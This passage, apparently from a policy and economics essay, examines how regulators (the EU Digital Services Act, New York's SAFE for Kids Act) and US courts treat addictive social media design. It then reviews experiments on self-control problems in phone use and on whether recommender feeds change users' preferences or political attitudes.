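Evidence of a preference shift has a narrower use, because the ban is mainly about behaviour. The guidelines do extend the idea of subliminal techniques to those that affect how people form values and opinions, a criterion the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective. A measured shift in users' values could support a case about such techniques, but the regulator would still have to show that the shift led to harmful behaviour, and the size of the shift from a baseline is not evidence of that.

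### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

*Just One More Video…* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, explains that Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. A regulator can establish a breach by showing that a platform failed to assess the risks properly or did too little about them, without showing that it manipulated anyone.

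In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok had failed on both counts. Its press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system. The Commission said that constantly rewarding users with new content puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may reduce self-control. It accused TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, and found the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system.

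TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its parent's global annual turnover. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Under that finding, Meta would have to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the finding's legal basis.

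Self-control measures are more useful here than under any of the other laws. A teenager who scrolls at midnight may be overriding a plan to sleep or may never have meant to sleep, and night-time usage logs don't distinguish these cases. Comparing use with what people wanted in advance would help to separate them, at least for users old enough to have a plan. Experiments with screen-time limits also bear directly on whether a platform's tools are effective. If people keep to a limit that takes a few minutes to override but dismiss one that takes a single tap, the Commission has evidence that TikTok could have made its tools more effective.

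A second finding against TikTok, from November 2026, comes closer to preference shift. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to a user's interest in a subject such as sadness or body image by showing more and more of it. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, notes that this echoes Amnesty International's research on how the feed can draw children who watch mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

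The Commission objects to repeated exposure and its effect on mental health, whether or not the feed changed what anyone wanted. A sad teenager who wanted sad videos from the start, and whose tastes never changed, could still suffer the harm the Commission describes. A shift penalty based on that teenager's initial preferences would even favour the videos. Evidence that the feed had deepened the teenager's interest would strengthen the case that the design was responsible, but only alongside evidence that the videos caused harm.

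### New York's rule about the feed itself

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, enacted in 2024, avoids most of these questions. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes the final rules, announced in July 2026. They restrict minors' access to feeds based on their previous likes or engagement, bar notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m., and require large platforms to check users' ages. Parents can consent to the restricted features. Platforms must comply from 25 January 2027, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026).

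The state calls these feeds addictive, but nobody has to prove that a particular feed is addictive. The consent rule doesn't depend on intent, covertness or harm either. If Maria were 15, a feed that had learned to show her excellent videos about veneer would need her parents' consent, while a chronological feed that kept her up all evening would not.

So neither a self-control measure nor a shift measure could show whether a platform had broken the law. Such measures could help legislators decide whether they had drawn the line in the right place. A trial like Kalra's in India, but with teenagers, could compare how far they exceeded their planned use with each kind of feed.

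### The American lawsuits

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a young woman sued over harm that she traced to her childhood use of social media. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed her. The case was about negligence, which means causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. It depended on her claims that the companies had designed their services to be addictive and that becoming addicted as a child had damaged her mental health. The jury did not have to decide whether the companies had changed her values or whether she would have approved of the change.

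The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), which left the $6 million award in place (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

In a case like this, a self-control experiment could show that a feature makes people in general use an app more than they want to. If the company ran the experiment itself, the results would also show that it could foresee the problem. But a plaintiff has to prove that the design harmed her in particular. If autoplay adds 15 unplanned minutes a day on average, it may add two hours for one person and nothing for another. The plaintiff would need evidence about her own use, such as failed attempts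 to cut down, and medical evidence that the use made her ill. Evidence that a feed shifted her interests towards videos about dieting could help show how the app made her ill, but a court compensates her only for the illness.

A larger case against Meta opened in federal court in Oakland in August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, accusing the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. These accusations involve intent and covertness, and the trial might have shown how to prove both in court. But it ended within about a week, before the jury reached a verdict, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

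Under the proposed settlement, Meta will place a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours, and limit the display of "like" counts. The cap resembles a commitment device, except that the states negotiated it on the children's behalf. It will stop a 14-year-old who meant to log off an hour ago as well as one who is in the middle of a conversation with a friend.

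## Evidence on how much use goes against users' own plans

A hard cap on daily use, like the one Meta accepted in its settlement, is easiest to justify if people spend a lot of time on an app against their own wishes. For adults, the most detailed evidence comes from the Digital Addiction experiment, which Allcott and colleagues ran between March and July 2020.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use. Each participant installed Phone Dashboard, an app that checked every five seconds what was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and left out TikTok. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps. In a later brief, the researchers called all of this social media use, although 44 of those minutes were spent in browsers.

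### Paying people to use their phones less

To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a three-week bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. The table shows how their daily use differed from that of participants without a bonus.

| Three-week period | Difference in daily use |
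|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes |
| Just after the payments | −19 minutes |
| The following three weeks | −12 minutes |

The payments cut use by 39%, so people valued much of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour. Their use also stayed lower after the payments ended, as it would if using the apps less had weakened a habit. But Allcott and colleagues mention that use may also have stayed lower because people learned something during the three weeks or let some of their online connections lapse.

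People who gave full weight to their habits would have cut back in advance, as Maria does when she hears of a coming charge, and most sharply just before the payments began. But most of the 5-minute drop came soon after the announcement, so the researchers relied on the second half of the waiting period, when use was only 2 minutes a day lower. That is 12% of the 16-minute drop their model predicts for such people.

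Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers sent three reminders. Participants had also foreseen the lasting effect of the bonus, so they seem to have mostly ignored a habit they knew about. This is some evidence against the view that people who foresee a habit have judged it worthwhile.

### Letting people set their own limits

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for limiting their daily time on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so participants had to decide before they were tempted. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend their limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all.

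Nobody paid participants to use the tool, yet 89% at some point set limits below their earlier use. In the final weeks, 78% still had such limits. If people had kept strictly to their limits, they would have spent 53 fewer minutes a day on their phones than before. But they often extended the limits, and their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Some people probably extended their limits in moments of weakness, and others for good reasons. Participants spent about half of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, and estimated that they spent another 4 minutes a day on the six apps on other devices. The limits therefore changed what people did on screens more than they reduced total screen time.

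Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The researchers measured this by asking them to choose between keeping it and receiving various sums of money, but carried out these choices for only 0.2% of participants. The sums were mostly positive, ranging from −$1 to $20, so anyone who answered carelessly would probably have appeared to value the tool.

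More generally, Carrera and co-authors showed in 2021 that people may take up commitment devices to please the experimenter or because they choose carelessly, not because they see a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Carrera's participants made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, while their own participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. They add that the people who used the limits most also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems.

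The correlation between setting strict limits and reporting a problem is the weaker evidence, since someone eager to please might do both. The lasting effect is more convincing: in the last week of the experiment, six weeks after the final survey, the limits were still reducing use by 19 minutes a day. Careless answers probably could not have produced that, although a wish to help the researchers might have contributed.

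Only 5% of the sample already used an app to restrict their phone use, which is puzzling if people want limits this much. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have overstated demand for limits, that existing tools may be too easy to evade, that people may not know about these tools, or that the time people waste may not be worth much to them.

### How 16% becomes 31%

The researchers' best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They calculated this figure with their model of habit and temptation rather than observing it directly.

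The researchers used the bonus to measure how strongly people respond to money. It acted as a price of $2.50 an hour and cut daily use by 56 minutes, so a price of $2.68 would cut it by an hour. The limits cut daily use by 24.3 minutes during the first three weeks, about as much as a price of $1.09 an hour would have. Assuming that the limits removed all temptation, the researchers took $1.09 an hour as the strength of that temptation.

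They then added the effect of habit. From the way the bonus effect faded, they inferred that if people permanently cut their use by one minute a day, their smaller habit stock would lead them to cut another 0.49 minutes. That cut would lead to a further 0.24 minutes, and so on. The total effect of removing temptation is therefore

$$24.3 \times (1 + 0.49 + 0.49^2 + \dots) = \frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

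This is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

Some of the assumptions are cautious. The limits probably didn't remove all temptation, and the researchers' estimates of its strength from other methods range from about $1 to $3 an hour. But the limits' effect faded slightly during the experiment, which doesn't fit the habit step, and nobody has yet observed a 31% reduction.

The reduction participants said they wanted falls between the two figures. Before the experiment, 42% were content with how much they used their phones. Nearly all the others wanted to cut back, by an average of 34%, or about a fifth of use across the whole sample. The question covered all phone use, including maps and email, so participants might have wanted to cut their use of the six apps by more.

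These people may not be typical. The adverts reached 3.3 million users, of whom 26,000 clicked and about 2,000 completed the study. Participants were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults in general. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, their estimate of overuse went up, but they couldn't adjust for whatever makes someone willing to install a monitoring app. They also excluded people who already used an app to limit their phone use. The pandemic had just begun, and 88% of participants said it had increased their phone use, though the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as conditions changed. The researchers also used the surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

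### What the overuse costs

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20.3 billion a year. In their model, the loss is the area of a triangle, or half the extra time multiplied by the temptation per hour. With 24.3 extra minutes a day and temptation of $1.09 an hour, each user loses 22 cents a day. Over three weeks that is $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people gave up to keep the limits. The annual total scales this loss up to 254 million users.

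They compare this loss with consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Estimates of the surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in the United States. Someone who uses Instagram more than they planned may therefore still be much better off with it than without it.

The $20.3 billion figure is calculated as if everyone were equally tempted, so it is too low if temptation varies. The loss grows with the square of temptation, so if half of all users had twice the average temptation and the other half had none, the total would be twice as large. The experiment suggests that people differ a lot. Self-control problems account for an estimated less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that tools people choose for themselves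 may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. The triangle also leaves out any lasting effects on people's lives.

### Whether people exaggerate their addiction

Surveys can make the problem look more widespread than it is. In Allcott and colleagues' first survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of severe addiction. Some of these signs are weak evidence of addiction. For example, more than 70% of participants checked their phones as soon as they woke up, possibly just to read messages from the night before. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19% thought their phones made them worse.

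People who call an ordinary habit an addiction would raise the survey figures even if they didn't want to change anything. The estimates of overuse are less vulnerable to this because they rely on what people did when they could set limits. Participants with neither treatment used the six apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. People may therefore overestimate how addicted they are and still underestimate how long they will spend on their phones.

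### Buying one more episode

In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied purchases on an app that sells short dramas, which are soap operas cut into episodes of about a minute. This avoided a problem with experiments, where people know that researchers are watching them. The most popular series had 80 episodes, of which the first nine were free. To see the rest, viewers bought packages of tokens, and larger packages cost less per episode. A $4.99 package covered about 8 episodes, while a $29.99 package covered the whole series.

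What people buy suggests how much they plan to watch. Suppose Maria intends to see only a few more episodes and buys the smallest package. If she keeps doing this until the end, she will need nine packages and pay about $45 for episodes she could have bought for $30. Among 11,512 American viewers, over three-quarters paid nothing. According to Bao, those who did pay intended, on average, to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51, and overspent by $5.51. The abstract of a newer version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*, gives the excess viewing as 82.1%.

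Buying a small package first may also be sensible. Maria might not know whether she will like the series, and might watch more than she planned because it turns out to be good. Bao (2026), in slides for *Just One More Clip*, tested for this by calculating what everyone who bought a $4.99 package at a given stage would have spent if they had bought the $9.99 one instead. Between episodes 10 and 40, the larger package would have cost them more on average, because many soon stopped watching. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them between 20 cents and $2.62.

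Viewers this far into a series should know whether they like it, so the savings are good evidence of a self-control problem. But only 254 of the 1,548 cases Bao tested fall in that range. The 82.1% also includes the extra viewing of people who bought small packages early on, some of whom were probably being careful. The figure is better treated as the gap between purchases and viewing than as the amount of viewing people regretted.

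### Why short videos may be harder to stop watching

Bao explains the overuse by how long temptation lasts. If a video has $n$ minutes, each worth $x$ to Maria compared with doing something else, and temptation adds $\kappa$ per minute for the next $\chi$ minutes, she watches whenever

$$nx + \min(n, \chi)\,\kappa > 0$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each minute of video is worth 6 cents less to a user than her alternative, but temptation adds 10 cents to each of the next two minutes. A one-minute clip feels worth −6 + 10 = 4 cents, so she watches it. The next clip is then just as tempting, so she never stops. A four-minute video feels worth −24 + 20 = −4 cents, so she doesn't start it. Longer videos protect her because, when deciding whether to start, she also counts later minutes that don't tempt her yet.

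The estimated average duration of temptation is 11.2 minutes in the newest abstract, up from 6.6 minutes in the 2025 version. Both estimates are much longer than a one-minute episode. Bao also used the model to simulate changes to the drama app.

| Change to the app | Average value to viewers | Platform's profit per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 |
| Remove the $4.99 package | $0.21 | $4.01 |
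| Remove the $4.99 and $9.99 packages | $0.32 | $3.64 |
| Set a default time limit, with a 50-cent cost of opting out | $0.06 | $3.87 |
| Require a five-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.07 | $4.61 |

Removing the smallest package helps viewers by making them decide about more episodes at once. All the changes in the table reduce the platform's profit, which may be why the platform hasn't made them.

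The direction of these effects is more reliable than the totals. Viewers gained an average of 21 cents from the unchanged app in the 2025 version, but lost 25 cents in the 2026 version, which allows for people learning whether they like the series. Whether the series benefits viewers overall therefore depends on details of the model, but similar changes to the app helped them in both versions.

Bao has also applied the model to TikTok, describing this in slides as a "fun exercise", and estimates that self-control problems cost American users $10.2 billion a month. This is about six times Allcott and colleagues' estimate for all social media. One reason is that Bao put temptation at 18.5 cents a minute (about $11 an hour), ten times Allcott and colleagues' figure. Bao's figure comes from viewers of an unusually gripping soap opera, who may not resemble people watching, for example, cooking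 videos on TikTok.

### Turning off personalization

Limits and payments affect a whole app, so these studies can't show how much of the overuse is due to the recommender system. A few experiments have changed only the personalization. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports one such experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers paid some participants to switch off personalization for four weeks and others to stop using Douyin altogether.

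Afterwards, people who had gone without personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also said they worked or studied more efficiently, and they viewed the app more negatively. Those who had given up Douyin completely showed no significant change in later use and reported worse mental health. Neither treatment changed cognitive ability or the polarization of opinions.

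This is hard to explain with a habit stock that depends only on the amount of past use, because stopping completely should then have weakened the habit most. Perhaps the habit depends on how rewarding each session is, so that people who kept opening a duller feed came to expect less from Douyin, while those who stayed away remembered it as it was. Alternatively, the algorithm may have made worse recommendations when logged-out users returned, because it had no recent data on them. But it had no recent data on those who had stopped using Douyin either, and their later use didn't fall.

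The team has since run a second round. The registry entry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao 2025), lists 750 planned participants in three equal groups, with treatment from December 2024 to January 2025, but gives no results. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues) reports that people in the group without personalization had to log out and could use Douyin only as guests. The survey also covers whether participants thought the recommendations got worse after the first month, which should help to test the missing-data explanation. The team registered the trial ten days after the treatment ended, so the registration protects less against choosing outcomes to suit the data than one filed in advance would.

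Two European experiments on TikTok also found benefits from less personalization. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 users for a week with their normal feed and a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they used TikTok less and controlled their use better, but enjoyed it less. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from taking part in it. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people, in which turning off personalization reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

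None of these published results shows how much of the lost viewing went against people's plans. Personalization makes a feed both more enjoyable and more tempting, and losing either reduces use. The fall in enjoyment suggests that users lost something they valued. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare how far people exceed their planned time with and without personalization.

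### Leaving a platform alone or together

Deactivation experiments instead measure well-being, comparing people asked to give up a platform for several weeks with people who keep using it. Allcott and colleagues report that in a 2020 experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and that in a 2025 experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. The bonus in the Digital Addiction experiment also raised well-being by 0.09, mostly by improving concentration and reducing distraction. An effect of 0.09 is between 25% and 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy.

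These gains are small, and people who gave up Douyin had worse mental health, so leaving doesn't always help. The gains also don't show whether people had wanted to use the platform less. People can misjudge how Facebook affects their mood, so they might use it exactly as planned and still feel better without it. They might also break their plans every night and feel no worse. Someone who leaves a platform by themselves may feel lonely because everyone else is still there.

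That last problem also affects estimates of consumer surplus, which measure what people would lose by leaving while others stay. Suppose, in another invented example, that Maria would need $50 to leave an app for a month while her friends stay on it, but would pay $10 for everyone, including her, to leave. The usual method values the app at $50 for her, although she would prefer that it didn't exist. Most of the $50 compensates her for being left out, a loss that the app itself creates.

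Allcott and colleagues summarize Bursztyn and co-authors (2025) as finding that social media's welfare effect is positive if each user is considered separately but negative once the effect on people who don't use the platform is included. Some users would rather that the platform did not exist, but they stay because they would miss out if only they left. The surplus of $50 billion to $300 billion per platform may therefore be weak evidence of whether people are better off with the platform.

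The long-run criterion doesn't detect this trap. If Maria plans to spend an hour a day on the app because her friends are there, and spends exactly an hour, she has no self-control problem. Setting herself a limit wouldn't help, because she wants everyone to cut back together. The trap and self-control problems can also reinforce each other. If Maria stays online longer than she planned, her friends have more reason to do the same, and their habits grow too.

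Some American parents have tried to solve the collective problem directly through the "Wait Until 8th" pledge. Allcott and colleagues describe how over 145,000 families have agreed not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed it, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

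## Evidence on whether feeds change preferences or only behaviour

In the Digital Addiction experiment, people who were paid to use their phones less kept using them less for weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that a habit had weakened. This doesn't show whether a year with a feed would change what a person cares about.

A study needs random assignment, an outside measure and persistence to show that a feed changed people's preferences. Random assignment means that researchers assign feeds by chance. Otherwise, people with gossip-filled feeds may be people who already liked gossip. An outside measure, such as a survey or a choice users make elsewhere, doesn't come from the feed. Researchers who see only clicks can easily mistake a change in what the feed offers for a change in what users prefer. Persistence means that the effect remains after everyone returns to the same feed.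 An angry feed may make users angry only while they read it.

Few studies have all three. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they wanted to see but did not change their feeds. The MovieLens experiment used random assignment, but it measured what users expected of films, which can change even if their tastes do not.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors published some of the earliest direct tests in 2013. In their laboratory experiments, people saw a recommender system's predicted rating before they rated television programmes and jokes. The researchers had altered some of the predictions. Participants' own ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, even when those were unrelated to their tastes.

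Seeing the predicted rating may have changed how much people enjoyed the joke. It may also have helped people who were unsure whether a mildly funny joke deserves three stars or four. The experiments didn't establish whether anyone's sense of humour was different a week later, but they give a reason to distrust ratings as an independent measure when people can see the system's prediction as they rate.

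### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a Chinese short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. In spring 2022, the platform had over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the clips' recommendation scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The paper compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

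The campaign backfired. Users in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign, and were still spending 3.6% more in the eighth week after it. Their total use rose by 2.2% and stayed up to 1% higher for six weeks. Only 18% of the boosted group received a clip, against 2% of the others, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that one short video nearly doubled their night-time use that week.

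Their explanation is that the algorithm had been showing too little celebrity content to some people who would have liked it. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little chance to find out. The boost produced new data, and the algorithm adjusted these users' feeds to match. To separate this from a change in the users, Luo and colleagues split viewing in each category into two factors:

$$\text{videos watched} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of recommendations watched}$$

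Suppose Maria's feed offers her 10 celebrity videos a day and she watches 3. A few weeks later she watches 6. If the feed now offers 20, she still watches 30% of them and only the feed has changed. If it still offers 10, then either Maria has changed or the feed has become better at choosing celebrity videos for her.

Both the feed's recommendations and the share of them that people watched changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was about 4% larger than in other users' feeds, and books' share was about 2% smaller. The categories that gained were mostly ones that celebrity fans had tended to see before the experiment, as we would expect if the algorithm had reclassified people as possible fans. People also watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category. This increase was no greater in categories close to celebrity content,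 so it doesn't look like a new taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had become better at picking videos within each category. They can't rule out that people had grown fonder of the app in general, but time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They predicted that the algorithm would learn most about users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

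Habit may also have played a part. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, but the mix of content changed. However, a week of late nights could have made staying up a habit, while the algorithm changed what people watched during those hours. The gradual fall in extra night-time use, from about 14% to 3.6%, would fit a fading habit.

This experiment randomly assigned users on a scale few academics could match, but nobody asked them what they liked, so it has no measure of their preferences independent of their viewing. Its evidence of persistence is also weaker than it appears, because the algorithm had gathered new data on these users and the feed didn't go back to what it had been after the boost ended. The platform could have settled the question by giving both groups an identical feed for a day and comparing what they watched. The study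 shows that a person's viewing can stay different for two months without any clear sign that their tastes have changed.

### Reordering other people's anger

Researchers know more about political attitudes because standard survey questions can measure them. Researchers also no longer need a platform's help to change what order its posts appear in. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues explain how a browser extension can intercept a platform's posts and reorder them before the user sees them.

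The same group used this method on X in the summer of 2024, a few months before the US presidential election. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reports two parallel experiments with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The researchers used a language model to look for political posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence. These posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. After three days of normal use, the treatment group in one experiment had them moved far down their feeds for a week, while the treatment group in the other had extra ones added. The control groups kept their usual feeds.

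*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar but much longer experiment on three platforms. A browser extension altered the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person was randomly assigned to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives favoured posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. The last two replaced some political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

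Both teams measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Day after the experiment |
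| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party | Day after the experiment |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, averaged | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | January 2025, with the new rankings still running |

These effects are small. On the wider index that Stray and colleagues used, which also covers willingness to be friends with people from the other party, the average effect was 0.027 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The researchers also compare the effect with the gap between the parties in the United States, which has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees undoes two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger mainly because the yearly growth is slow.

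There are reasons to be cautious about each result. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found effects on only three. They detected none on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for partisan violence. People with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially if their feeds included added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Some participants dropped out before the last survey, which drew 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. Piccardi and colleagues had a smaller sample, and the true effect of moving hostile posts down could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Their two treatments also had almost equal effects, although one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%.

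Still, the two experiments found effects in the same direction. Participants' suspicions probably don't explain the results, since almost three-quarters of those in the shorter experiment said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X.

It is less clear whether either study found a change in preferences. Piccardi and colleagues also asked short questions within the feed, and people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness there. This difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings towards the other party was still present in that survey, a day later. Piccardi and colleagues say they didn't test whether it lasts longer.

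Stray and colleagues argue that the effects they found are sustainable because a platform could keep the new ranking running indefinitely. That is a good answer for a platform that wants to reduce hostility. But if people's feelings would return to their old level soon after the ranking stopped, the feed was maintaining a state of mind and hadn't given them a new outlook. Maria might feel warmer towards the other party this month only because the last fifty posts she saw from its supporters were kind. Her beliefs about those people would have changed, but not what she values in people.

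### Turning the algorithm on and turning it off

Before these studies, the largest experiments had found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. Stray and colleagues list four changes: fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, no political adverts, and a return to chronological order. None detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. Kalra's experiment with random videos in India also found no difference in political attitudes.

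Experiments with YouTube-style recommendations had similar results. Naijia Liu and co-authors (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and steered its recommendations towards either balanced or one-sided political videos. They found that short-term exposure to one-sided recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

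Like Kalra's experiment, the election experiments are limited because everyone was already using a personalized feed. If years of use had changed people's opinions, and those opinions lasted, removing the algorithm for a few months would make no difference. The result would be the same if the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

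| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, possibly by chance |
| Views on policies and current events | 0.12 more conservative | No detectable change |
| Party loyalty and affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Conservative share of accounts followed | Up 0.17 | No detectable change |

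An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. The change probably came from the content, because the algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and cut posts from news organizations by more than half. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

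People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that, by the end of the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Maria could therefore turn the algorithm off and still see much of what it had introduced her to. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain why earlier studies found no effect from switching algorithms off. Her list of followed accounts works a little like a habit stock, because it carries the influence of past use into the present. Her values may not have changed, and she may just not have updated the list.

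Chance can't easily explain the pattern, but differences between people might, because the lottery decided only who switched feeds and not which feed they had used before. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the result didn't change, but they accept that people who like to control their own feeds may also react differently to an algorithm. The best test would switch the algorithm on for a random half of a group who have never used it, switch it off again and survey everyone some months later. In this experiment, the last survey came at the end of the seven weeks, so we know that participants' opinions had changed but not whether the change lasted.

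### Opinions, beliefs and values

Even a lasting change in answers to these surveys might not be a preference shift, because many of the questions mix values with beliefs. Suppose Maria thinks prosecutors should treat everyone alike, and she considers their investigation of a politician acceptable. After seven weeks of posts saying that they have singled out that politician, she calls the investigation unacceptable. She is applying the same principle to different information. If that information is false, we can object that the feed misled her without having to show that it changed her values.

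Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring values when they asked people to rank policy areas by importance. Switching the algorithm on moved these rankings by 0.11 standard deviations towards Republican priorities such as immigration, crime and inflation. But rankings can also change because beliefs do, since someone who sees many posts about burglaries may conclude that crime has got worse and rank it higher. Party loyalty, which is more deeply rooted, didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

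Researchers could measure values more directly. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but left those questions out of the survey afterwards. Repeating the questions would have taken a few minutes per person.

On present evidence, a feed can change what people think about current events within weeks and make them feel slightly warmer or colder towards political opponents. Nobody has yet shown with random assignment, an outside measure and a long follow-up that a feed changed what people value. This gap matters for the shift penalty, but it isn't evidence that feeds leave values unchanged, because the studies best placed to detect a change either didn't measure values or ended too soon.

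### Slow persuasion by a chatbot

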